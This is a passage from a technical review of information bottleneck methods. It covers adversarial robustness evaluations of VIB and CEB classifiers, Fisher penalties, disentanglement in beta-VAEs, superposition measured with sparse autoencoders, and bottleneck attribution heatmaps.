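CEB made this network moderately more accurate on corrupted images, but the network still had almost no robustness to adversarial attacks. The deeper ResNet-152 gained more under attack, with accuracy rising from 0.09% to 17.09%. CEB also adds noise to the features during training, and the experiments did not control for this noise, so the corruption results cannot show that keeping fewer bits caused the improvement.

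### The 2021 re-evaluation

Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, asked whether the attacks in these experiments had been strong enough. They were concerned about gradient obfuscation, in which damaging changes exist but an attack can't find them by following the model's gradients. The one-bit code based on the faint pixel is an extreme case. Its output stays constant until the pixel crosses 0.5, so the gradient is zero. An attack that starts from the original image would therefore never change it, and the measured robust accuracy would be 100%.

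Restarting the attack from random points can expose such a code. If the attacker may change the faint pixel by up to 0.05, a random starting point lies on the wrong side of the threshold 40% of the time. One start therefore reduces robust accuracy to 60%, and ten starts reduce it to 0.6%.

On MNIST, VIB networks scored above 10% against a one-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by 0.5. This was suspiciously high, because a change of that size can turn every image the same grey, after which no classifier should do better than guessing, or 10%. The networks' gradients were therefore not always pointing towards the most damaging changes. Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD with 40 steps and a limit of 0.2 per pixel, and the VIB networks' robust accuracy fell to zero as the number of random restarts increased. With a limit of 0.1, enough restarts could bring it below that of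 the undefended baseline.

On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks had higher accuracy against single-start PGD than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained network. Korshunova and colleagues therefore distrusted the attack and replaced it with a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, which used up to 200 steps, up to ten restarts and several losses. The undefended networks' accuracy then fell to zero. The best CEB network reached 15.8% when each pixel could change by at most 8/255.

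That score came from one network, and results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed. Korshunova and colleagues trained ten networks per setting and excluded those that performed no better than chance. They suggest that poor initialisation and the difficulty of training bottleneck models could explain the variation, though some of it may be due to attacks that still failed to find damaging changes. For the best network, they plotted the loss around a few test images and found large flat regions, which would explain why attacks that follow the gradient of the usual loss made little progress.

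*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) offers a rough comparison with adversarial training. It reports that a different CIFAR-10 network, trained with a fast form of adversarial training, scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack at the same limit of 8/255. The stronger evaluation lowered that network's accuracy by about nine points, whereas it took some of the undefended networks in the 2021 study from above 45.8% to zero. But accuracy on unaltered images was lower with adversarial training, at 79.8%, while the CEB networks stayed above 90%.

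A second toy problem shows that VIB can also fail where the ideal bottleneck would succeed. Each input has two features. The first lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. The sign of the first feature is the best one-bit code, and an attacker usually needs a large change to reverse it. But a simple VIB classifier also used the second feature, and changing that feature by 1 often fooled the classifier.

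Korshunova and colleagues list stochastic gradient descent and the approximate objective among the possible causes. VIB's noise may also contribute, because it can hide the sign of the first feature when that feature is close to zero, and the second feature then helps to predict the label.

"A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models" concludes that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence. It calls its experiments "inconclusive as to whether IB models offer adversarial robustness gains" over the undefended deterministic baseline. The MNIST results point against a gain, but some CEB networks on CIFAR-10 were significantly better than the baseline even under the strongest attack.

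### Recent defences and AutoAttack

AutoAttack has since become a common test. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) describes it as three attacks that use the model's gradients and one, called Square, that uses only its outputs. A defence succeeds on an image only if it resists all four attacks.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applied AutoAttack to MID, a privacy defence that limits the information a model's predictions carry about its input. The networks identified people in FaceScrub photographs, and the attack could change each pixel by up to about 8/255.

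| Accuracy of a ResNet-152 | Undefended | MID |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Square alone | 0.2% | 88.8% |
| AutoPGD, untargeted | 0% | 0.9% |
| All four attacks | 0% | 0% |

MID would have looked highly robust if tested with Square alone. A smaller network gave the same pattern, with 88.0% under Square and zero overall. The gradient attacks succeeded and the gradient-free search failed, which is the reverse of the usual symptom of gradient obfuscation. The MID results don't cover every bottleneck loss, but the zero overall is clear evidence that limiting information does not by itself make a classifier robust.

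Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, combined a bottleneck with adversarial training. Their method penalises information about the input and filters out features that share little information with the labels. Adding it to three adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under five attacks by an average of 3.07 percentage points, which suggests that it modestly improves a defence that already works. Without adversarial training, their network reached 35.86% accuracy against PGD. This result is harder to interpret, because CEB and even undefended networks had also looked robust when tested with PGD.

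*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) also proposes a defence based on the bottleneck, and cites a survey in which adversarial training remains the strongest baseline. It aims to recover the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unaltered images, a more limited goal than replacing adversarial training with compression.

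### Penalising sensitivity directly

If the objective does not limit how fast Z changes with the input, a researcher can add a term that does. Pensia and colleagues use the Fisher information of the code with respect to the input:

Φ(Z|X) = E[‖∇ₓ log p(z|x)‖²].

Φ is large when a small change to x greatly changes the probabilities of the codes. For a linear encoder with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, Φ equals the sum of the squared weights, so the new term is an ordinary squared-weight penalty. The faint-pixel encoder, with a weight of 300, has Φ = 90,000, and the bold-pixel encoder, with a weight of 6, has Φ = 36, although their VIB losses are identical.

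When an input x changes by a small Euclidean distance δ, the divergence between the old and new code distributions is at most about δ²Φ(x)/2, where Φ(x) is the sensitivity at x. Pensia and colleagues state this as an equality for every direction, which cannot be right in general, because a code that ignores a pixel doesn't change when that pixel does. The expression is an upper bound because Φ adds up the sensitivities in all directions, and an upper bound is enough for their robustness argument.

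The argument considers a classifier that takes a majority vote over many random codes. Its margin m is the probability of the winning class minus that of the runner-up. For any positive η, the share of inputs on which no change of size δ can alter the decision is at least

P(m² > η) − δ²Φ(Z|X)/η,

apart from terms that become negligible for small δ. With δ = 0.05, this guarantees unchanged decisions on about 91% of images for the bold-pixel encoder and on none for the faint-pixel encoder. Φ is also an average, but it averages a local rate of change, so a low value leaves room for only a small share of highly sensitive inputs.

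The full objective of Pensia and colleagues contains a compression term and a Fisher term, which raises the question of which one produces the robustness. They prove that, for a continuous input with d dimensions,

I(X;Z) ≤ h(X) − (d/2) log(2πe·d / (Φ(Z|X) + J(X))),

where h(X) and J(X) depend only on the distribution of the input. A low sensitivity therefore forces I(X;Z) to be low as well. The converse is false, since the faint-pixel encoder holds at most 1 bit and is extremely sensitive. Pensia and colleagues also mention that removing the compression term had no notable harmful effect on the learned representations. Both the theory and this observation suggest that the Fisher term does the work and that some compression follows from it.

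The experiments are weaker than the theory. On MNIST, a small network with no Fisher penalty classified 2.6% of images correctly after a one-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1. Increasing the penalty raised this accuracy up to a point but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under PGD was lower but followed the same trend, and even stronger attacks defeated the classifier. A bound that holds for small changes may be of little use for changes of the size attackers make.

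### Prunable and low-rank networks

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study compression of the weights instead. They find that networks tend to be easier to attack when a few neurons or a few directions dominate each layer, which makes the networks easy to prune or to approximate at low rank.

The explanation relies on the operator norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a change to its input. The squared weights of the 100 × 100 identity matrix sum to 100, and it stretches every change by a factor of 1. A matrix with a single entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere has the same sum of squared weights, but it stretches a change along one axis by a factor of 10. This second matrix has rank 1, so storing it takes little memory, and an attacker needs to find only the one direction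 that it stretches.

More generally, a matrix W has singular values, which give its stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. Let σ₁ be the largest, and suppose that the k largest account for a share 1 − e of the total. If the k-th largest equals (1 − s)σ₁, then the top k add up to at least k(1 − s)σ₁. The total cannot exceed √h times ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of squared weights, where h is the width of the layer. Together these facts give the bound of Barsbey and colleagues:

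σ₁ ≤ ((1 − e)/(1 − s)) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F.

The bound rises as fewer directions dominate (a smaller k) and as the dominant ones become more unequal (a larger s). It is exact for the identity matrix, but for very low ranks it is looser than the simple bound σ₁ ≤ ‖W‖_F. For the single-entry matrix, it gives a factor of 100 when the true factor is 10. A rising upper bound does not prove that sensitivity rises, so the argument depends heavily on the experiments.

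Such comparisons need a fixed weight scale, because doubling all the weights in a ReLU network without offsets increases the operator norms but changes no decision. Barsbey and colleagues held the sum of squared weights constant in several experiments. In one, they trained a network with 400 hidden neurons on MNIST and gradually increased a penalty that concentrates the weights in a few directions. The network kept its accuracy under heavier pruning, but its robust accuracy fell sharply. The damaging changes lined up with the dominant directions and grew relative to the image's own representation, as the explanation predicts.

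They tested the bound by varying the rank of a network with two hidden layers. The bound correlated at 0.947 with the increase in loss under attack. More compressible convolutional networks and transformers were also less robust to AutoPGD attacks, which had a limit of 8/255 for networks with full adversarial training and 2/255 for the others. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the more compressible networks remained less robust. The weakness also carried over when they trained an encoder on CIFAR-100, froze it and fitted a new classifier for CIFAR-10.

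Another experiment tested the effects of concentrated weights and large weights separately. Both made a network more vulnerable to attacks designed for each image, but only concentrated weights also made it vulnerable to a universal attack, in which the same change works on many images. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because an attacker can use a dominant direction in the weights whatever the image.

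Pruning complicates the practical advice. An adversarially trained network with a penalty for concentrated weights never matched the accuracy of the unpruned ordinary network, but it did considerably better than the ordinary network after both had lost many filters. Barsbey and colleagues reduced the damage by making the dominant filters more equal in size during training. Some researchers propose a different source of vulnerability, superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

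These results do not show that lowering I(X;Z) makes networks vulnerable, because none of the experiments limited how many bits the representation carries about the input. Weights that are easy to compress can still pass on all the information in the input, and adding heavy noise after an identity matrix removes information without making the weights easier to prune.

The Fisher penalty can miss differences in sensitivity to attack. With standard Gaussian noise, Φ is the sum of the squared weights, so it equals 100 for both the identity matrix and the single-entry matrix. The penalty treats them as equally sensitive, although an attacker can move the single-entry matrix's code ten times as far with an input change of the same size.

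*Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) argues that a bottleneck placed late in a network should resist attacks better than an early one, because more layers can filter out adversarial noise before it. The argument relies on the fact that information about the input cannot increase from layer to layer, but the effect of an attack still can. For example, two layers that each double a change to the input make it four times as large, even if the second layer holds fewer bits than the first.

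## Whether compressed features are easier to interpret

The bottleneck objective cannot favour a code that people can interpret over one they can't, just as it could not favour the encoder that uses the bold pixel over the one that uses the faint pixel. If a bottleneck makes features easier to interpret, another part of the training method must be responsible, such as the form of the noise or the decoder.

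"Interpretable" can mean at least three things. A representation may have few things to inspect, each of its units or directions may have one meaning, or its meanings may match concepts people already use.

Compression helps interpretation most clearly by reducing the number of distinct values a person has to examine. A code with two values sorts all inputs into two groups, and a person can look through examples of each. But when the input fully determines the label, the minimal code for the label is just a copy of it, so inspecting the code shows what the model predicts but not how it reached the prediction. A compressed representation can also be spread across many units, and its groups may not match familiar concepts. Kolchinsky and colleagues, for example, found that eight of the ten digits ended up in one cluster.

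### Four codes for two bits

Suppose each picture shows a shape that is round (a = 0) or square (a = 1) and red (b = 0) or blue (b = 1). All four combinations are equally common, and the label names the combination. The code (a, b) has one unit for shape and one for colour. The code (a, a XOR b) has the same first unit, but its second unit is 1 for round blue shapes and square red ones, a group that no ordinary word describes. Each code still determines the other, because b = a XOR (a XOR b).

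Reversible recoding never changes mutual information, which follows from the data-processing inequality. Let Z′ = g(Z), where g is reversible. Z′ is computed from Z, so I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z). Z can be recovered from Z′, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Z′). The two are therefore equal, and the same argument applies to mutual information with the label. Both codes score 2β on the bottleneck objective, as does every other reversible recoding of them.

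A training method needs some further preference to choose between these codes. One option is to penalise total correlation,

TC(Z) = Σⱼ H(Zⱼ) − H(Z),

which is zero exactly when the units are independent. Another is to limit the decoder, for example by giving it one linear yes-or-no output for shape and one for colour.

| Code | Bits about the input | Total correlation, bits | Meaning of the units | Factors that linear outputs recover |
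|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 2 | 0 | Shape, colour | Both |
| (a, a XOR b) | 2 | 0 | Shape, no familiar meaning | Shape |
| (a + b, a − b) | 2 | 1 | Two mixtures | Both |
| 2a + b | 2 | 0 | Both factors in one unit | Shape |

Penalising total correlation rules out only the third code. Requiring linear outputs rules out the second and fourth, because a linear output can get colour right in at most three of the four cases with either code. Together, the two preferences leave only the readable code. However, the designer had to name shape and colour as the outputs, and identifying them was most of what learning an interpretable code was supposed to achieve. A linear decoder with one score for each of the four combinations would not distinguish the first two codes, because both place the combinations at the corners of a square.

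The distribution of the data can also favour one representation over the other. If only 10% of the shapes are square (a) and, independently, only 10% are blue (b), then a and a XOR b share 0.21 bits of information, while a and b share none. A penalty on total correlation therefore favours (a, b) over (a, a XOR b).

### What β-VAE adds to the bottleneck

VIB already contains a preference of this kind. If its reference distribution r(z) has independent coordinates, as a standard Gaussian does, the penalty splits into three parts:

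E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(X;Z) + TC(Z) + Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ) ‖ r(zⱼ)).

The last two parts are the slack in the VIB bound. I(X;Z) is the same for every reversible recoding, so only the slack can make the penalty lower for one recoding than for another.

The variational autoencoder (VAE) uses the same penalty but has no label. Its decoder is trained to reconstruct the input from Z. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced, multiplies the penalty by β, where β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. It is meant to disentangle the representation so that each unit encodes one factor of the input. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a separate penalty on total correlation. Similarly, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses one term to control how much information passes through the bottleneck and another to control how that information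 is arranged across units.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) provide the clearest evidence that a stronger penalty leaves fewer units to inspect. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, they trained two models on images of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the position over four units, and small changes to a unit sometimes made the reconstructed dot jump. The model with β = 150 used two units, and small changes to them moved the dot smoothly.

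In another experiment, Burgess and colleagues used dSprites, a dataset of small white shapes on black, and gradually raised the amount of information that the code could hold. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructions showed only position. Size appeared at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. Burgess and colleagues explain this order by how much each factor improves a pixel-by-pixel reconstruction, but a person describing the images might well mention shape first. The model received the true factors as its input, with a separate noise level for each, so the experiment shows which factors survive compression, but not whether a network can find those factors in an image.

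### Why the axes sometimes line up

For a standard Gaussian reference, rotating the codes causes the same difficulty as the XOR recoding. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) gives an example with three facial factors: head angle a, skin brightness s and hair length h. A rotation replaces the first unit, a, with 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h and mixes the other two in a similar way. No unit has a simple meaning any more, but reconstruction is just as good because the decoder can undo the rotation, and the penalty is unchanged because the standard Gaussian is the same in every direction.

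Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, reach the same conclusion about the β-VAE objective. They show that with a Gaussian encoder and reference distribution, raising β amounts to rewarding noisier codes, apart from a change of scale. Some noise is useful, because without it the code can become a lookup table in which similar images have unrelated codes. With too much noise, the code contains little information about the image. The noise level doesn't pick out meaningful axes in either case. They obtained better disentanglement, with little or no loss in reconstruction quality, by choosing a reference distribution that changes under rotation.

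β-VAEs nevertheless tend to line up with the true factors, and *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* describes this as a consistent result. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) also notes that the objective gives no reason for it. Rolínek and colleagues found a reason in a detail that programmers had adopted for convenience. The usual encoder adds independent noise to each unit, so it cannot produce the rotated version of its own noise, and the loss that programs actually minimise does depend on the rotation.

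A linear decoder with two units shows how this works. Let dⱼ be the amount by which the image changes when unit j changes by 1, and let σⱼ be the noise in that unit. The noise adds

σ₁²d₁² + σ₂²d₂²

to the squared reconstruction error. When the noise is small, the penalty depends on it almost entirely through the product σ₁σ₂. If that product is fixed at c, the best division of noise between the units gives an error of 2c·d₁d₂.

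Suppose one factor changes the image three times as much as the other, and they affect different pixels. With one factor per unit, d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 1, so the error is 6c. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both units have d = √5, and the error is 10c. The readable code therefore has the lower loss. But if the two factors change the image by the same amount, the error is the same for every rotation. This applies to the horizontal and vertical position of a round dot, so the mechanism does not favor those axes over a pair of diagonals.

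The mechanism also favours axes that change the pixels in orthogonal directions, but the concepts people use may not do so. Suppose a factor f₁ brightens the first pixel and another factor f₂ brightens both the first and second pixels. If the factors are independent and have equal variance, a linear model that follows the principal directions of the data will mix them in both units, storing 0.53f₁ + 0.85f₂ in one and −0.85f₁ + 0.53f₂ in the other.

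*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) proves that some combinations of reference and encoder have only one best solution among all the rotations. This removes the ambiguity, but that solution can still be one that nobody would choose as an explanation.

### A test with more than 12,000 models

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without further assumptions. For any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many reversible recodings in which the new variables have the same joint distribution as the factors but each one depends on every factor.

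Two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, can be recoded as two new variables that are also independent and evenly spread, but that each depend on both factors. One way is to transform each factor to follow a standard normal distribution, rotate the plane by 45 degrees, and transform each coordinate back to an even spread between 0 and 1. Either pair could generate the same images, so a method given only the images cannot determine which pair produced them. If its code is disentangled with respect to one pair, it is entangled with respect to the other.

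The theorem does not rule out success on real data, where a method may happen to exploit some structure in the factors. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image datasets with known factors. They used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method, and scored the results with six measures of disentanglement.

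The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. The seed mattered enough that a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. β-VAEs therefore seem unlikely to line up with the factors as consistently as the 2021 paper claims, even if the mechanism Rolínek and colleagues describe pushes them in that direction.

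Good runs are hard to recognise. The measures all need the true factors, and quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error or the size of the penalty, did not reliably identify the best models. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the method's settings on one dataset and using them on another. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model. Choosing settings at random would do so about half the time.

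| Where the chosen settings were tested | Same measure | Random measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, new seed | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Random dataset | 59.3% | 54.9% |

So an engineer with only unlabelled data can do little better than chance, and labelling the factors requires already knowing the concepts.

The experiments also revealed a problem with penalizing total correlation. As the penalty grew, total correlation generally fell in the random codes that the encoder draws, as intended, but it generally rose in the codes' means, which researchers normally inspect. Noise can hide a correlation between units. For example, if two units have identical means that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the means are perfectly correlated but the correlation between the random codes is only about 0.01.

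*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures do not always agree on which representations are disentangled. Neither version tested whether people understand the models better, and Locatello and colleagues list interpretability among the uses they did not examine. They did test whether higher scores let a new classifier learn from fewer examples, and found no reliable benefit.

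### When features outnumber dimensions

Limiting the number of dimensions can make a representation harder to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a small network that squeezes n features into m < n numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If S is 0.9, each feature is active in 10% of inputs. The training loss is the squared error of x′, with more weight on some features than on others.

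The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for the first feature and always output the average value of the second. It can also store both in superposition by setting h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8. The first output is 0.8, and the ReLU turns the second, −0.8, into 0, so the network recovers both features exactly. If x₁ is still 0.8 but x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, both wrong.

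The shared code produces errors only when both features are active. If each is active with probability p = 1 − S, the expected loss is p²/3 for the shared code and p/3 − p²/4 for the dedicated code. The shared code has the lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Its loss is about a ninth of the dedicated code's at p = 0.1, but four times as large at p = 1, when both features are always active.

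Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between the benefit of storing another feature and the interference it causes. In a purely linear network, positive and negative interference are both harmful, and storing more features than dimensions never helps. The ReLU is essential because it removes negative interference when only one feature is active.

*Toy Models of Superposition* gives an example of a network with five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five as the points of a pentagon.

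In a regular pentagon with arrows of length 1, fully activating one feature adds 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 would remove the unwanted 0.31s but also lower the correct output from 1 to 0.69. If the first neuron points along one of the arrows, it takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features. A reading of 0.31 could mean that the second or fifth feature is fully active, or that the first is weakly active. So no neuron responds to only one feature, although each feature still has its own direction.

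This can happen without losing information. If the two features in the smallest case are never active together, h determines both exactly, yet one neuron still has two meanings. However, a bottleneck on I(X;Z) could in principle reduce superposition by removing features that are not needed to predict the label. If it removed three of the five features, the other two would fit into two dimensions without interference.

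Even then, nothing in the objective would align the features with neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a representation by any invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, does not change what the network computes. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom and makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but superposition can still prevent it.

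### Counting effective features

In a real network, nobody knows the true features, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the SAE's output to estimate how crowded a layer is. They add up the activation of each dictionary entry over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry a share pᵢ, from which they compute the number of effective features F and its ratio to the number of neurons N:

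F = exp(H(p)), ψ = F/N,

with H(p) in nats. Five equally used features in two neurons give F = 5 and ψ = 2.5. If one feature instead accounts for 60% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F falls to about 3.4 and ψ to 1.7. Bereska and colleagues interpret a ψ above 1 as superposition. H(p) is the entropy of the activation shares, so F measures neither I(X;Z) nor the description length that some researchers use to judge SAEs.

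Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons at different levels of sparsity. Values from the SAE correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights, which is good evidence that F can rank toy models. In real networks, F depends on the SAE. With a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary grew, because the SAE split features into finer pieces. The researchers therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings instead of reading F as a literal count. Their figures for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, range from 5,600 to about 10,000.

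ψ also says nothing about the angles between features. Two equally used features in two neurons have ψ = 1 whether they are at right angles, with no interference, or 60 degrees apart, where each activates the other at half strength.

Two of their experiments help separate the causes of unreadable neurons. In the first, they gradually reduced the number of dimensions in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The reversing network needed about 12 effective features. With fewer dimensions than that, it began to fail, and ψ did not rise above 1. Bereska and colleagues suggest that superposition was impossible because the features in these tasks are active too often. This explanation agrees with the calculation for two features.

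In the second experiment, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut F by up to half. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons respond to several features, probably because the network spreads each feature over several neurons in case some are switched off. A neuron can therefore respond to many features even in a layer that has relatively few, so a low F does not show that the neurons are easy to interpret.

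### Whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues also suggested that attackers might exploit the interference between features. In the pentagon, suppose an attacker can change the five inputs by a total Euclidean amount δ and wants to raise one output that is already active. The attacker can raise it by δ without superposition, but with superposition can also raise the two neighbouring features and lower the two opposite ones, raising the output by √2.5 · δ, or about 1.6δ. If the features have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions, this factor is the square root of the number of features per dimension.

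Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models, with features active in between 10% and 100% of inputs, and attacked each by changing its inputs by 10% of the average input size. Models with sparser features stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable, apart from a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Their main attack was weak because it took only one gradient step, but with an attack calculated from the model's weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

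This experiment is causal, but Gorton and Lewis controlled sparsity, which alters the data as well as the superposition, so the extra vulnerability could partly come from the data. They argue that the change in the data should reduce vulnerability, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for the attack to use. The pentagon calculation also gives a mechanism, so superposition is the most likely explanation in these models.

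Gorton and Lewis then kept the data the same and added adversarial training, in which half of the loss came from attacked inputs. This made the toy models more robust and reduced superposition, meaning that the models stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about half as large. But many of the adversarially trained models were more robust than other models with equal superposition, so the number of features per dimension cannot fully explain their robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features also matters.

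For real networks, they used versions of ResNet18, a small image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. Their SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately with the same number of active entries. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other change that would have this effect. But adversarial training might concentrate the activations in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the features overlap. The experiment shows that adversarial training lowers the SAE's error, but not that superposition fell, let alone that a fall in superposition made the networks robust.

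They also found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active SAE entries in the last stage of a ResNet18 from 126 to 351. This correlation is consistent with attacks working through many interfering features, but more entries could also become active because the attack pushes activations into an unusual region.

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They trained networks against PGD attacks of increasing strength and measured F.

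| Networks | Effect of adversarial training on F |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Rises, to as much as twice the original value |
| Small networks, ten classes | Falls by up to 60%, mostly in early layers |
| One hidden layer of 8 units | Falls for every task |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | Rises, even for ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Falls by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Rises, to as much as four times the original value |

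F thus tended to rise when the task was easy for the network's size and to fall when it was hard. Exceptions included cases where mild adversarial training raised F and strong training lowered it. Bereska and colleagues chose the training, tasks and network sizes themselves, so these are causal effects on F. However, their statistical analysis pools measurements on clean and attacked images. If attacks activate more SAE entries, as Gorton and Lewis found, part of a rise in F may come from the images rather than from a change in the network.

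The link between F and robustness is only correlational, as Bereska and colleagues acknowledge, because they never changed superposition directly to see whether robustness changed too. Their results refute the claim that a network must have fewer effective features to be robust, but not the claim that interference makes networks vulnerable. A layer of 512 neurons that goes from 100 to 200 effective features still has a ψ below 1, so it can represent all of them without interference. The extra features could make the network more robust if they are harder to attack.

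The two papers may also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. ResNet18 is a small network for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Bereska and colleagues' account predicts that F would fall there, which fits the lower SAE error. But F rose in the late layers of their own ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is harder to reconcile with Gorton and Lewis's view that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. To settle the matter, researchers would need to change the interference in a real network without changing its accuracy or training data, and Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this.

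Both papers also mention evidence that adversarially trained networks have features that people find easier to understand. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to lower superposition, which lets a neuron have one meaning. Bereska and colleagues reply that this cannot be the general explanation if F sometimes rises, and suggest that adversarial training may instead replace shortcuts with features closer to human concepts. Neither team asked people to name the features or predict what the networks would do.

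## Explanations and concept models built with a bottleneck

A bottleneck can serve as an explanation if it limits units people can already read, such as image regions, sentences or named concepts. The designer chooses these units in advance, so training doesn't have to find readable ones. It remains uncertain whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model used, because a wrong explanation can still seem plausible. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the railway tracks in a photograph of a locomotive. The heatmap may be inaccurate, or it may correctly show that the network recognises trains by their tracks.

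### Image regions scored in bits

Schulz and colleagues take an image classifier that someone has already trained, leave its weights alone and add noise to the activations of one middle layer. An activation R becomes

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise. For each image, the program searches for the values of λ that minimise the classification loss plus β times an information penalty. The penalty is the same kind of upper bound as in VIB, with one term for each activation. Adding the terms at each location and stretching the result to the size of the image gives a heatmap in bits per pixel.

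For a normally distributed activation, the penalty at λ = 0.5 averages 0.64 bits, compared with a true mutual information of 0.5 bits. At λ = 0.9, both are about 3.2 bits. Because the penalty is never less than the true information, the classifier can do without any region assigned zero bits. But the original network may still use that region when no noise is added. For example, if a photograph shows two cats, the method may blank out one because the other is enough. Someone who reads the heatmap as a record of what the network used would wrongly conclude that it ignored the second cat.

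One test of faithfulness is to replace the network's weights with random ones and see whether the heatmap changes. When Schulz and colleagues randomised the final layer, the similarity between the old and new heatmaps fell by about 0.4. Some older methods produced nearly the same heatmaps even after the researchers randomised a large part of the network, so those heatmaps could not have explained its decisions.

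Another test covers the image tile by tile, once starting with the highest-scored tiles and once with the lowest-scored. With a good heatmap, the classifier's confidence falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The tile score below measures the gap between the two confidence curves. For a human-drawn box of n pixels around the object, the box score is the share of the n highest-scored pixels that lie inside the box. Grad-CAM is a standard method based on a network's last convolutional layer, and GuidedGrad-CAM is a more detailed variant.

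| Heatmap method | Tile score, ResNet-50 | Tile score, VGG-16 | Box score, ResNet-50 | Box score, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Bottleneck | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

The bottleneck's large advantage is on the box score, which mostly measures plausibility. A faithful heatmap for a network that recognises trains by their tracks would score badly on it. The tile score is closer to a test of faithfulness, and the bottleneck and GuidedGrad-CAM score almost the same on it. Schulz and colleagues also tuned their own method on the tile test, but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors had suggested. They did not test whether the heatmaps helped anyone predict or correct the classifier.

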